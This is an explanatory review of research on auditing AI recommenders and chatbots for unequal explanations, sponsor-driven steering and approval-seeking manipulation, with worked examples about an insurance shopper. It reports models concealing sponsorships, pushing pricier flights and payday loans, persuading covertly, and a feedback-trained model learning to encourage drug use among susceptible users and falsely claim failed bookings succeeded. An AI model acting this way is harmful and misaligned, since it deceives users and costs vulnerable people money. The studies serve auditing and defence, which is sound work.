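The sentences are about equally long, so a test of reading level might find little wrong. The serious difference is the missing deductible. If Dana has an illness that costs at least $7,000 a year to treat, the plan will cost her at least $10,720 that year, not the $3,720 she would expect from the monthly price. Robert's version is also less enthusiastic, which here makes it more useful. (Either version could also fail to mention that the insurer had paid for the placement, which needs a test of its own.)

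### Early findings on length and variety

Luo and colleagues compared the length of film explanations that five models wrote for men and women. All five wrote more for women. GPT-3.5 wrote an average of 86.3 words for women and 80.6 for men, while GPT-4's averages differed by one word.

The men and women had different viewing histories and could get different films, so this was not a fixed-item comparison. Some films may take more words to explain. Length also doesn't show who got the better explanation, because six extra words can add a fact or padding.

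*Fairness-Aware Explainable Recommendation over Knowledge Graphs* (Fu, Xian and colleagues, 2020) compares how varied the explanations given to different users are. It studies systems that link customers and products in a network of facts and recommend items by following paths through it, with the path also serving as the explanation. A customer might see a bracelet because someone who bought the same key chain also bought that bracelet, or a sweater because she had bought the brand before. These explanations are closer to the system's real reasons than text that a separate model adds afterwards.

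Fu and colleagues measured variety as the chance that two of a user's paths, picked at random, are of different kinds:

diversity = 1 − [sum over all kinds of n(n − 1)] / [N(N − 1)]

Here n is the number of paths of one kind and N is the total. Ten paths split evenly between two kinds score 1 − 40/90 = 0.56. If nine are of one kind and one is of the other, they score 1 − 72/90 = 0.20.

One study compared the most active 5% of customers with everyone else in four sets of Amazon purchases. The less active customers got worse recommendations, and the paths used to explain them were less varied. For CDs, one system's average NDCG, a measure of ranking quality, was 0.065 for the less active customers and 0.158 for the most active. Re-ranking the paths to limit the gaps in quality and variety raised these figures to 0.077 and 0.161.

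Some of the gap in variety is unavoidable, because the system has fewer true reasons to offer a customer who has bought little. Fu and colleagues did not ask customers whether more varied reasons helped them choose.

### How models justify decisions about other people

Veldanda's May 2026 study comes closer to a fixed-item comparison. It used 80 scenarios, 20 each from hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgment. Each had two versions that differed only in the person's demographic details, usually signalled by a name. The prompt stated the decision, and the model only had to explain it. Five models explained both versions of each scenario, which gave 400 pairs of explanations.

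| Measure | Average difference within a pair | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 29.9 words | 0.46 |
| Number of distinct reasons | 3.7 | 0.77 |
| Tone, from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive) | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Hedging, weighted by strength and divided by length | 0.0096 | 0.81 |
| Reading level | 2.0 school grades | 0.86 |
| Variety of words | 0.045 | 0.59 |
| Share of specialist terms | 1.1 percentage points | 0.77 |
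| How much the explanation changes when the decision is reversed | 0.126 | 0.57 |

Veldanda's figures do not establish the conclusion that all eight measures showed significant disparities, with effect sizes from small to large. The figures do not reflect which person got the higher score, so any change in wording counts as a disparity. The effect size is the average of these unsigned differences divided by their standard deviation. If chance alone produced the differences, and the signed differences followed a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ, the unsigned differences would average 0.80σ with a standard deviation of 0.60σ. The effect size would then be about 1.3, larger than any in the table. Veldanda did not report a comparison between two names from the same group, which would have shown how much the wording changes even when the group stays the same.

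The results that show the direction of each difference are more informative. Explanations about women were 17 words longer than those about men and gave 1.25 more reasons. Explanations about Muslims gave 1.55 fewer reasons than those about Christians and were about half a school grade harder to read, although this comparison rests on only eight scenarios. Differences by race and age were small and not statistically significant.

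The average difference in length also varied by model, at 74 words for Qwen3 32B and 13 for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen3 sometimes wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about the other. One possible cause is that long reasoning left little room for the explanation, since responses had a length limit and Veldanda removed any written reasoning before scoring them. Whatever the cause, someone trying to contest a refused loan would be badly served by such a short explanation, particularly where the law entitles them to one.

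In all 80 scenarios, the prompt describes a third person, such as an applicant, patient, borrower or defendant. None varies the identity of the user who asks for the explanation, so the study is relevant to a bank that uses a model to write to rejected borrowers, but it does not show how a chatbot would explain an insurance plan to Dana. The study also did not have people rate the explanations, so it is unclear which differences readers would notice.

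### Explanations written for a particular reader

*MisinfoEval* (Gabriel, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT-4 to explain, in a way that would appeal to a described reader, why news headlines were true or false. It then changed one of the reader's traits at a time.

| Reader described | Words | Reading ease (higher is easier) | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 40.7 | 92.6 |
| Conservative, white, "uneducated" man aged 30–49 | 58.4 | 56.0 | 78.0 |
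| The same, but educated | 63.2 | 38.4 | 96.5 |
| The same, but Black | 58.3 | 59.3 | 71.4 |
| The same, but female | 58.6 | 51.6 | 87.8 |
| The same, but 65 or older | 56.0 | 55.0 | 81.7 |

Changing the reader's politics made almost no difference. Explanations for the Black reader were the least formal, although his stated education was the same as the white reader's. The default explanation was closest in style to the one for the educated reader, so people with less schooling may lose most when a system does not adapt.

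Tailoring also seemed to help. In a test with 157 people, those whose explanations matched at least two of their five traits judged 86% of headlines correctly, while those with poorer matches judged 77% correctly. But the poorly matched explanations may have put readers off, which could account for some of the gap. In a larger set of ratings, readers found badly matched explanations less helpful (2.61 out of 4) than untailored ones (2.71), while well-matched ones scored 2.90.

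A reviewer found faulty reasoning in 24% of GPT-4's explanations, even though the model was always given the correct label.

### Should explanations differ because readers do?

A beginner and an insurance broker need different explanations of a deductible, so giving every user the same wording is a poor goal. Recent experiments with real users support adapting explanations, but mostly when the system bases the adaptation on something the user has written or asked.

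Munduku had 122 people write about four situations, such as choosing a phone plan, and used software to estimate which kinds of information each person emphasized. The participants then read recommendations for events such as a concert. Each recommendation came with six sentences, and only their order changed. When the order followed the reader's own emphasis, people answered 86.5% of comprehension questions correctly. They scored 66.0% with another participant's order, 63.9% with an order based on everyone else's average, and 73.0% when a language model chose the order from the reader's profile.

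People could no longer see the text when they answered the questions, so their scores partly measure memory. Better understanding did not make people detectably more likely to accept the recommendation, which is a good reason not to judge explanations by sales.

In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 50 people without medical training summaries of health research. Comprehension scores averaged 9.03 for summaries written by experts and 9.83 for summaries that a chatbot wrote after the reader had asked it questions. Tailoring may not explain the whole difference, because everyone read the experts' summaries first and asking questions may itself have taught people something.

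Broad labels for users' education or expertise work less well. In *ELI-Why* (2025), Joshi, He and colleagues had GPT-4 answer "why" questions for readers with an elementary, high school or graduate education. Human raters matched its answers to the intended level only 50% of the time, compared with 79% for answers collected from the web. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), experts, who needed the help least, thought an assistant that adapted to users' expertise suited them better, while non-experts preferred the ordinary version.

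People with similar knowledge may also want different amounts of detail. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn and Alikhani (2025) found that how much people valued complete or selective explanations depended on the person and the decision.

An auditor can test whether knowledge accounts for differences in the explanations users receive by comparing users from different groups who have shown the same knowledge, for example on a few short questions. If the explanations still differ by race or income, the system is using group membership as a proxy for knowledge.

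Satisfaction ratings cannot replace a test of understanding. In the study by Chan and colleagues, readers' ratings of a summary had almost no correlation with how well they understood it. The survey in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (2025) asked whether the text helped people understand what a recommendation was based on, but a reader could agree even if the stated reason were invented. Studies can also exclude the people most likely to struggle with the explanations. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) describes a user study that required participants to have at least a high school degree because the generated explanations might be hard to read.

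### When simpler explanations withhold information

Simplifying an explanation helps when it makes the facts that matter to a choice easier to understand, but removing those facts withholds information. Dana's explanation could have kept all four facts from Robert's: "You pay $310 a month. If you get ill, you also pay the first $7,000. You can see 60 local doctors but no specialists outside the county." This version has 27 words, the same number as the one she got, and its sentences are shorter.

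A length limit can force a choice between background and substance. Gupta and colleagues compared two circuit explanations with the same limit. The one for the disabled, low-income student used all its space on basic concepts, while the one for the wealthy student went on to the later steps of the solution. A beginner may need the definitions, but also needs a way to get to those later steps.

Added background can introduce errors too. When Chan and colleagues gave models a profile of the reader, the share of added explanatory claims that a judging model could verify fell from 67% to 52% for GPT-4o and from 64% to 51% for GPT-5.2. The drop is large enough to justify checking tailored explanations separately, although an unverified claim is not necessarily false.

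For an insurance plan, every version should state the monthly price, the deductible, any limits on which doctors the user can see, and any exclusion that affects the user's stated needs. Definitions and examples can vary, and each version can link to further detail. The auditor can then ask readers how much they would have to pay before the insurer paid anything. If readers of the simpler version answer correctly less often than readers of the fuller version with similar knowledge, the simplification has left out or obscured something they needed.

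## Testing for steering that serves someone other than the user

A chatbot can describe an insurance plan accurately but recommend it because the insurer pays for each sale. Steering means shifting a user's choice through what a system shows, ranks first, leaves out or praises. Every recommendation does this to some extent, and a good one does it for the user's benefit. To detect steering that benefits someone else, an auditor has to test cases where the user's interests conflict with the company's and check whose interests the recommendations serve.

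### How to tell steering from help

Suppose plans D and E give Dana the same cover, but E costs $90 a month more and its insurer pays the site a commission. If the assistant recommends E in 5% of runs without the commission and 55% with it, the commission raises the rate by 50 percentage points. Each user who takes E instead of D pays $1,080 more a year.

A full test has five steps:

1. Choose two options that differ mainly in something users clearly care about, such as price.
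2. Tell the system that the worse option has a sponsor, and pick the sponsor at random so that a brand's reputation cannot explain the result.
3. Repeat the requests with no sponsor.
4. Vary who the user appears to be, and compare the rates.
5. Let real people use the system, record what they choose, and ask what they noticed.

The last step matters because a system that tries to manipulate people more often does not necessarily succeed more often. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) therefore separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. Its experiments cover public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India.

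### A sponsored flight at twice the price

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. Each model had instructions from the site to favor three sponsoring airlines, chosen at random. When a user wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, the model had to recommend one of two flights. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other cost $500 to $699, so the sponsored one was usually more than twice the price, though the paper describes it as nearly twice as expensive.

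Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The average rate was 64.1% for users with high-status jobs, such as neurosurgeons, and 48.6% for users with low-status jobs, such as warehouse workers. At typical fares, following the advice would cost users in the first group an average of about $480 each and those in the second about $365. The smaller loss could still do more harm because warehouse workers have less money to spare.

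Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both did better than most, but in different ways. Gemini's overall rate was 37%, but it depended heavily on the user's status. The paper gives three different rates for low-status users: 27%, 8% and 0%. Only the appendix's figures, 65% for high-status users and 8% for low-status users, fit both the overall rate and the reported gap of 57 points.

Claude recommended the sponsored flight in 28% of runs overall, with a gap of only two points. The rate depended mainly on whether Claude reasoned before answering. It never recommended the sponsored flight with extended thinking, so it must have done so in more than half of the runs without extended thinking. Auditors who tested only one setting would have concluded either that Claude always protects users or that it usually fails to.

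The status gap may reflect users' reasons for travelling rather than their status, since a model might offer the cheaper flight to anyone in trouble. The high-status users mostly wanted a holiday, a concert or a visit to friends, while the low-status users had urgent problems, such as a relative who had lost a carer. Pairing every job with every reason for travelling would separate the effect of status from the effect of urgency.

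Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, provide cleaner evidence about money. They repeated the experiments in May 2026 with ten open models and two from OpenAI, and in one test they stated how much money the user had. GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight in 10% to 15% of runs when the user had $500, about 70% when the user had $5,000, and about 90% when the user had $200,000. A user with $500 could not have bought the sponsored flight, but a user with $5,000 could, so affordability explains only part of the rise. Raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% of the fare barely changed the rate. The model was responding to how much the user could bear to lose, much more than to how much the site would gain. (Wealth also changes what models recommend when there is no sponsor at all.)

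The models were following the site's instructions, but the user still gets bad advice, and the site is responsible for its instructions. Better instructions may not be enough. When Wu and colleagues added a line telling the models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, in many cases above 90% of the time. A company that adds such a line therefore has to test whether it works.

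### What the models left unsaid

In a second experiment, the user had already chosen the cheaper flight and asked the assistant to book it. The table shows how often five models brought up the sponsored flight anyway, and what they did in those cases.

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight (first experiment) | Brought it up unasked | Described it more favourably | Did not disclose the sponsorship |
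|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 96% | 37% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 70% | 71% | 64% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 36% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 19% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 74% | 2% | 98% |

The last three columns average the paper's detailed results over both kinds of user and over runs with and without reasoning. The abstract's figure of 94% for GPT-5.1 covers only runs with reasoning for low-status users. The rates for Claude are lower in the paper's text than in its table.

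Mentioning an alternative can help a user, but this one cost at least $500 more. Claude almost never praised it above the user's chosen flight, but also almost never said that the airline was a sponsor. Grok praised it nearly every time but disclosed the sponsorship more often than the other models. Which of the two ranks higher therefore depends on whether an auditor measures praise or disclosure. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, so a fact-checker would have passed every model.

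The disclosure figures are less certain than the recommendation rates, because a language model judged whether each reply had disclosed the sponsorship. When Maier and colleagues gave the same replies to three judging models, one counted concealment in 5% of them and the other two in about a third. An early version of their test also gave the judge the model's hidden reasoning, which contained the word "sponsoring". The judge therefore counted the sponsorship as disclosed, and the measured concealment rate was 3%. The judge should receive only what the user sees, and people should check a sample of its decisions.

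### Payday loans for people in trouble

The most serious results concern payday loans, which are short-term and very expensive. Wu and colleagues told ten models to promote two payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. The users had problems such as being a few hundred dollars short for rent due in a few days, or being unable to afford a brother's insulin. Nine of the ten models suggested the lenders at least 60% of the time, including GPT-5.1 at 71%. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in at most 1% of runs, which shows that a model can take account of a sponsor's instructions and still decline to promote a harmful product.

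Maier and colleagues report even higher rates: 200 out of 200 runs for the two OpenAI models, and 958 out of 1,000 for the open models. However, they counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so a warning against payday loans would count as promotion. They inspected 30 replies and put the overcount below 2%, but even if all 30 were counted correctly, the true error rate could be close to 10%.

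Mentioning a payday loan is not always wrong, because someone who needs insulin today may have no better source of money. An auditor should check whether the reply lists cheaper help first, such as a hospital's assistance programme, and whether it states what the loan would cost.

### Asking for a neutral table

Maier and colleagues also used the flight experiment to test whether users could protect themselves by adding one of four short requests to their message.

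| Request added by the user | Sponsored picks, ten open models | Sponsored picks, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| List every flight in a neutral comparison table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, and do not discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
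| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |

The paper's title attributes the drop to the table, but the request for a table also told the model to pick the cheapest flight. That instruction worked nearly as well without a table, and no run tested a table alone. The drop was large whichever model did the judging. The starting rate for the open models ranged from 47% to 71% depending on the judge, but the rate after the table request was below 2% with all three. The results of asking the models to disregard sponsors give a rough idea of how often they would pick the expensive flight if there were no sponsor, which neither study measured directly.

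For insurance, "the cheapest acceptable one" would be poor advice, because the plan with the lowest monthly price may have a $7,000 deductible. Dana could instead ask for a table of monthly prices, deductibles and doctors covered, with a column showing which insurers pay the site. The table would help only if the site had given the assistant all the plans. If a sponsor can keep a rival's plan out of the search results, even a neutral table will omit it.

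Relying on such requests would also create a new inequality, since they protect only the people who know to make them.

### Whether people notice

The flight experiments used invented users, who could not be persuaded or become suspicious. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 real American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 titles, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. A randomly chosen fifth of the books shown were sponsored, so people who ignored sponsorship would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

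| Condition | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Listing sponsored books first made little difference, but persuasion more than doubled the share of people who picked a sponsored book. The warning and labels lowered that share by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The five models did not differ significantly.

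Salvi and colleagues calculated the detection score by asking people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero. Only 22% of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but those who did correctly identified the promoted books 80% of the time. Someone could see a label, think the advice was fair, and report no bias, so the low score in the labelled condition does not mean that most people overlooked the labels.

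The chatbots promoted sponsored books partly by making the others look worse. They added caveats to books without a sponsor far more often than to sponsored ones, and described them in 67 fewer words on average. Caveats and flat descriptions of the alternatives predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than anything the chatbot said in its favour. This is a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. Auditors can still test for these tactics by switching which item is sponsored and checking whether the description of the originally sponsored item becomes shorter or more negative.

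### How much harm the book experiment shows

Salvi and colleagues describe their results as manipulation, but the results are stronger evidence of influence than of harm. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they matched the person's request as well as the others in the list. They also cost nothing extra, so a participant who took one may have lost little or nothing.

After choosing, people could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between conditions. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion conditions. On the search page it fell by 1.2 points, which could be chance. Most people who had kept a promoted book therefore still wanted it.

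The researchers take this as a sign of genuine conviction. The evidence is weak because most people in every condition preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so few of them can have cared much about their choice. A fall of 5 points from about 35% also means roughly one in seven of those who had kept the book changed their minds.

The recommended option was clearly worse in the flight experiments, but nobody made a decision, whereas people did decide in the book experiment, but the promoted option was not clearly worse. Neither line of research includes an experiment in which real people spend their own money and the sponsored option costs more.

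The book results also matter for ad design. Google extended ads to its AI search summaries on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026, as Maier and colleagues recount. *LLMAdBench* (2026) distinguishes ads beside an unchanged answer from ads inside the answer. Ads inside the answer may read smoothly until a label makes them feel intrusive. The gap between 26.8% and 61.2% suggests that keeping sponsors from influencing the model's words protects users better than labelling the words they influenced. An auditor should therefore first check whether the model writing the answer has information about who the sponsors are.

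### Learning to manipulate the users who respond

A system can also steer users to benefit its own company, with no advertiser involved. Companies want users to approve of their chatbots, and a model trained to win approval may learn that different users approve of different things.

Suppose 2% of the people who ask a chatbot about a harmful habit approve when it encourages them. Honest advice wins approval from 70% of the other users and 30% of this group. Encouragement wins approval from 20% of the others and 90% of this group. The overall approval rates are:

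honest with everyone: 0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.692

encouraging to everyone: 0.98 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.214

encouraging only to the 2%: 0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.704

Training that maximizes approval favours the third policy, provided the model can tell who belongs to the 2%. A user model makes that possible.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained the small model Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In conversations resembling therapy, the model learned to encourage behaviour such as drug use among the 2% of users who rewarded that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Each user's background contained hints about their character, and the researchers report that the model did not need to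 be told that a user was gullible.

Common safeguards worked poorly. The trained models often scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, and any difference disappeared when only 2% of users were susceptible. Mixing in safety examples improved the test scores without removing much of the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In a booking task, it stopped the chatbot from falsely telling users that a failed booking had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

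The simulated users were designed to be exploitable, so the experiment shows what such training can produce but not how often it does so. Later evidence suggests that real users' ratings could also reward harmful behaviour. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Approval would therefore have been a bad guide to whether these users were well served, though the finding does not show that Claude learned to target anyone.

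*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving a chatbot already in public use, reports that thumbs-up ratings were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users tended to give them at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model could raise its score by flattering users. The team used the ratings only as one of several scores for ranking possible replies.

An average score will not reveal a policy aimed at 2% of users. Auditors need counterfactual tests in which the user seems dependent on the chatbot in one version and independent in the other. The developer should also read the conversations whose ratings rose most after an update.

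### Personalization and a model's independence

Knowing more about a user could make a model more likely to give in to them. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found that this depends on the situation. They gave nine models the same prompts with and without a profile of the user, with details such as age, job and personality. A judging model then compared the two replies, so a result of 50% means the profile made no difference.

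Models given a profile of the user were generally warmer and hedged more. When users asked for personal advice, knowing the user made the models more willing to challenge the user's view of the problem. The personalized reply accepted that view more readily than the unpersonalized one in only 27% of comparisons. When users argued with the model about a public issue, the personalized reply was more open to the user's position in 73% of comparisons. Adding irrelevant neutral text had no such effect in the one model the researchers checked.

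In another test, two copies of one model argued with each other for ten rounds. A profile alone did not make the defending copy abandon its position significantly more often, but objections based on invented personal experience did, as did arguments for something the second copy wanted now at the expense of a long-term goal. All the users were simulated. Not every change was a failure, since personal experience can be a good reason to change one's mind.

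Newer models may resist pressure better, at least on factual questions. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) cites a test of 22 models in which advanced ones accepted a false claim stated with authority in at most 11% of questions, compared with 80% for an older model. Choosing an insurance plan has no agreed correct answer, so that result doesn't show whether a chatbot would stick to good advice when Dana objected.

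### When engagement rewards changing what people want

A recommender that maximizes engagement over months can succeed by serving the tastes users have, or by shifting users towards tastes that are easier to serve, perhaps because the catalogue has more items of that kind. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that the usual measures of engagement do not distinguish between the two.

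Suppose the recommendations Dana sees change her actual preferences from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.58, 0.77). Plan B, with the vector (−0.5, 0.9), was worth −0.27 to her by her original preferences and is now worth 0.40, which is the only value the site records.

Carroll and colleagues propose scoring the same choices again by preferences that the recommender did not shape. They use the user's initial preferences and those the user would have developed by seeing random items. The second comparison allows for the fact that tastes change anyway. In a simulation, the total scores were:

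| What the recommender maximizes | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences formed with random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement plus the other two scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that maximized long-term engagement scored best on the usual measure, but the items people chose from it had no value to them when judged by their initial preferences. Adding the other two scores to its goal fixed this but reduced engagement by 30%, which a company might be reluctant to accept.

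The researchers built the simulation so that the system would benefit from shifting users' preferences, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ. Such shifts aren't always bad, since people often value tastes they have acquired. The method flags changes that deserve a closer look, but someone still has to decide whether users would welcome them.

An auditor of a real service can't observe preferences directly and would have to estimate them from choices. A small set of users who see random items for some months would provide the comparison. The auditor should calculate the shift in preferences separately for each group of users, because a recommender gains most by changing people whose tastes are expensive to serve.

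## Correcting unfair treatment inside the system

An operator that finds an unfair difference can change the user data the system receives, how it learns, or how it orders and words its results. Earlier changes affect every later step but usually require retraining. Changing the results takes less work, but it can only rearrange what the earlier steps produced.

### Removing attributes from the input

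Deleting a field such as sex or age takes almost no effort, but *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations* (2018) reports that user vectors can still reveal the trait.

Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022), in *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, measured how much information about gender remains in a recommender trained only on which films or songs people had chosen. They trained a separate classifier to guess each user's gender from the recommender's vector for that user. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of men and women it identified correctly, was 0.71 for films and 0.72 for music, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

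Deletion can also backfire, as when hiding one trait from shopping agents widened the price gap between rich and poor users.

### Training user vectors that hide an attribute

Ganhör and colleagues then tried to remove gender from the vectors themselves. They added a second program, called an adversary, that tries to predict gender from the user vector. The adversary learns to reduce its own error, while the recommender adjusts the vectors to minimize

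recommendation error − λ × adversary's error

where λ sets how much hiding gender matters. A vector does well if it predicts what the user will choose but gives the adversary little to work with.

| | Gender guessed from ordinary vectors | Gender guessed after the correction | NDCG before | NDCG after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.707 | 0.572 | 0.621 | 0.593 |
| Music | 0.717 | 0.609 | 0.211 | 0.206 |

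The correction hid much, but not all, of the information about gender. The adversary may have contributed little to the lower ranking quality (NDCG). The researchers picked the version that hid gender best, which usually came at the end of training, and by then the ordinary recommender also scored only 0.591 and 0.206.

The figures for guessing gender come from new classifiers trained after the recommender was finished. These classifiers consistently did better than the adversary used in training, so an auditor should train a new classifier too. Each protected attribute needs its own check, because a vector that hides gender may still reveal age. *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (2024) removes several attributes at once. *Post-Training Attribute Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2024) changes the vectors of a finished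 recommender, which avoids retraining it.

Hiding an attribute does not make recommendations equally good. If the site has little data about older customers, it will serve them badly whether or not their vectors reveal their age.

### Adding a fairness term to the training objective

A more direct approach is to penalize the gap in quality during training. Yoo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring User-side Fairness in Dynamic Recommender Systems*, minimize

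recommendation error + λ × log(1 + e^gap)

where the gap is the quality for the advantaged group minus the quality for the disadvantaged group. Ranking quality is awkward to train on, because a small change to a vector usually leaves the order of items unchanged and so gives no hint about which way to adjust it. The researchers therefore replaced the yes-or-no question of whether a wanted item comes first with a smooth estimate of its chance of coming first.

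The fairness term is 0.77 when the gap is 0.15, 0.69 when the groups are equal, and 0.62 when the second group is ahead by 0.15. The term therefore keeps favoring the second group after the gap has closed, and the method relies on the recommendation error to counteract this. If the operator has misjudged which group is worse off, the term will favor the group that is already better off.

Yoo and colleagues treated the group with less data as disadvantaged, which meant women in a set of film ratings and customers who wore larger sizes at a clothing shop. But *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Boratto, Fenu and colleagues, 2022) found that the smaller group does not always get worse recommendations. An operator should measure the gap before choosing which group to favour.

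Adding the term to the same recommenders shrank the gap by an average of 49% and lowered overall quality by 2.4%. The gap was 37% smaller than with an adversary. However, quality rose by only 2.1% for the disadvantaged group and fell by 3.4% for the advantaged group, so much of the improvement in fairness came from serving the advantaged group worse.

### Re-ranking the results

Re-ranking leaves the recommender alone and changes the lists it produces. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*, start with a list of N items for each user and choose K of them to show. Let S(i, j) be the predicted relevance of item j to user i, and let W(i, j) be 1 if the system shows that item and 0 if it does not. The method chooses W to

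maximize the sum over all users and items of W(i, j) × S(i, j)

subject to |average quality in group 1 − average quality in group 2| ≤ ε

and exactly K items shown to each user.

Quality is a score, such as NDCG, for each user's new list, and ε is the largest gap the operator will accept. Without the limit on the gap, the solution would be each user's K highest-scoring items. The method works with any recommender and needs no retraining, though for a large site a computer can usually find only an approximate solution.

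Suppose the insurance site's lists score 0.60 for group 1 and 0.45 for group 2, and the operator sets ε to 0.05.

| Outcome | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before re-ranking | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Improve group 2's lists | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Worsen group 1's lists | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Some of each | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.05 |

All three outcomes meet the limit. In the third row, nobody in group 2 gains anything. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-served group worse off.

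Maximizing predicted relevance does not prevent levelling down. The original lists already show the items with the highest predicted relevance for each user, so the system has no obvious way to improve group 2's lists, but it can always make group 1's worse.

Li and colleagues' results follow this pattern. They compared the most active 5% of customers with everyone else in three sets of Amazon purchases. For groceries, the correction lowered one recommender's NDCG, a measure of ranking quality, from 0.683 to 0.500 for the active customers and raised it from 0.361 to 0.392 for the others. About 86% of the reduction in the gap came from worse lists for the active customers. Average NDCG still rose, from 0.389 to 0.401, because the less active customers far outnumbered the active ones.

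Even that gain may be hard to repeat on a live site. *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rahmani, Naghiaei and colleagues, 2022) lists this method among those that assume the re-ranking program has data on which items are truly relevant, whereas a real site has only predictions. When the researchers repeated the experiment with predictions, using eight datasets, six recommenders and two ways of grouping users, the gap shrank by 42% on average, but results varied widely. When they grouped music listeners by activity, re-ranking changed nothing for three of the six recommenders, two of which already served the less active listeners slightly better.

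Re-ranking also cannot show an item that is missing from the original list. Yoo and colleagues found that re-ranking often made little difference because the items that disadvantaged users wanted had received very low scores and so were not on the list.

One simple safeguard is to set a minimum for each group. If the insurance site requires at least 0.60 for group 1 and 0.45 for group 2, only the second row of outcomes is acceptable. If re-ranking cannot meet both minimums, the site needs better information about group 2, perhaps by asking its members a few questions. Some loss may be unavoidable when users compete for the same thing, such as a job.

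Operators should be cautious about published success rates for all these methods. Boratto and colleagues collected 15 corrections for recommender systems and could get only eight to run. When they tested those eight under the same conditions, few reduced unfairness substantially, and the ones that did rarely succeeded on both fairness measures.

### Instructing or retraining a chatbot

The easiest correction to try with a chatbot is an instruction to be fair. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro, 2026) tested three such instructions on small versions of Gemma, Llama and Mistral. The models received ten items from a real user's history and recommended five news stories or jobs. Each request referred to the person as "this user", "her", "him" or "them", or by a role such as "a senior citizen". The researchers compared how much each identity changed the list.

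In the best case, an instruction to reflect on possible biases made Llama's job recommendations 74% more even across age groups. But Llama's suggestions for senior citizens also became less accurate, with their score falling from 0.41 to either 0.36 or 0.26, depending on whether the paper's table or its text is right about which scores belong to which instruction. Gemma's recommendations became nearly three times as uneven by gender under every instruction. The measure of evenness has the same weakness as FaiRLLM's gap, since it also improves if the lists change a lot for everyone.

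Instructions can cause stereotyping too. When the researchers told the models to avoid gender bias and referred to the user as "her", the models recommended more stories about women's sports and achievements because the wording had drawn attention to the user's gender.

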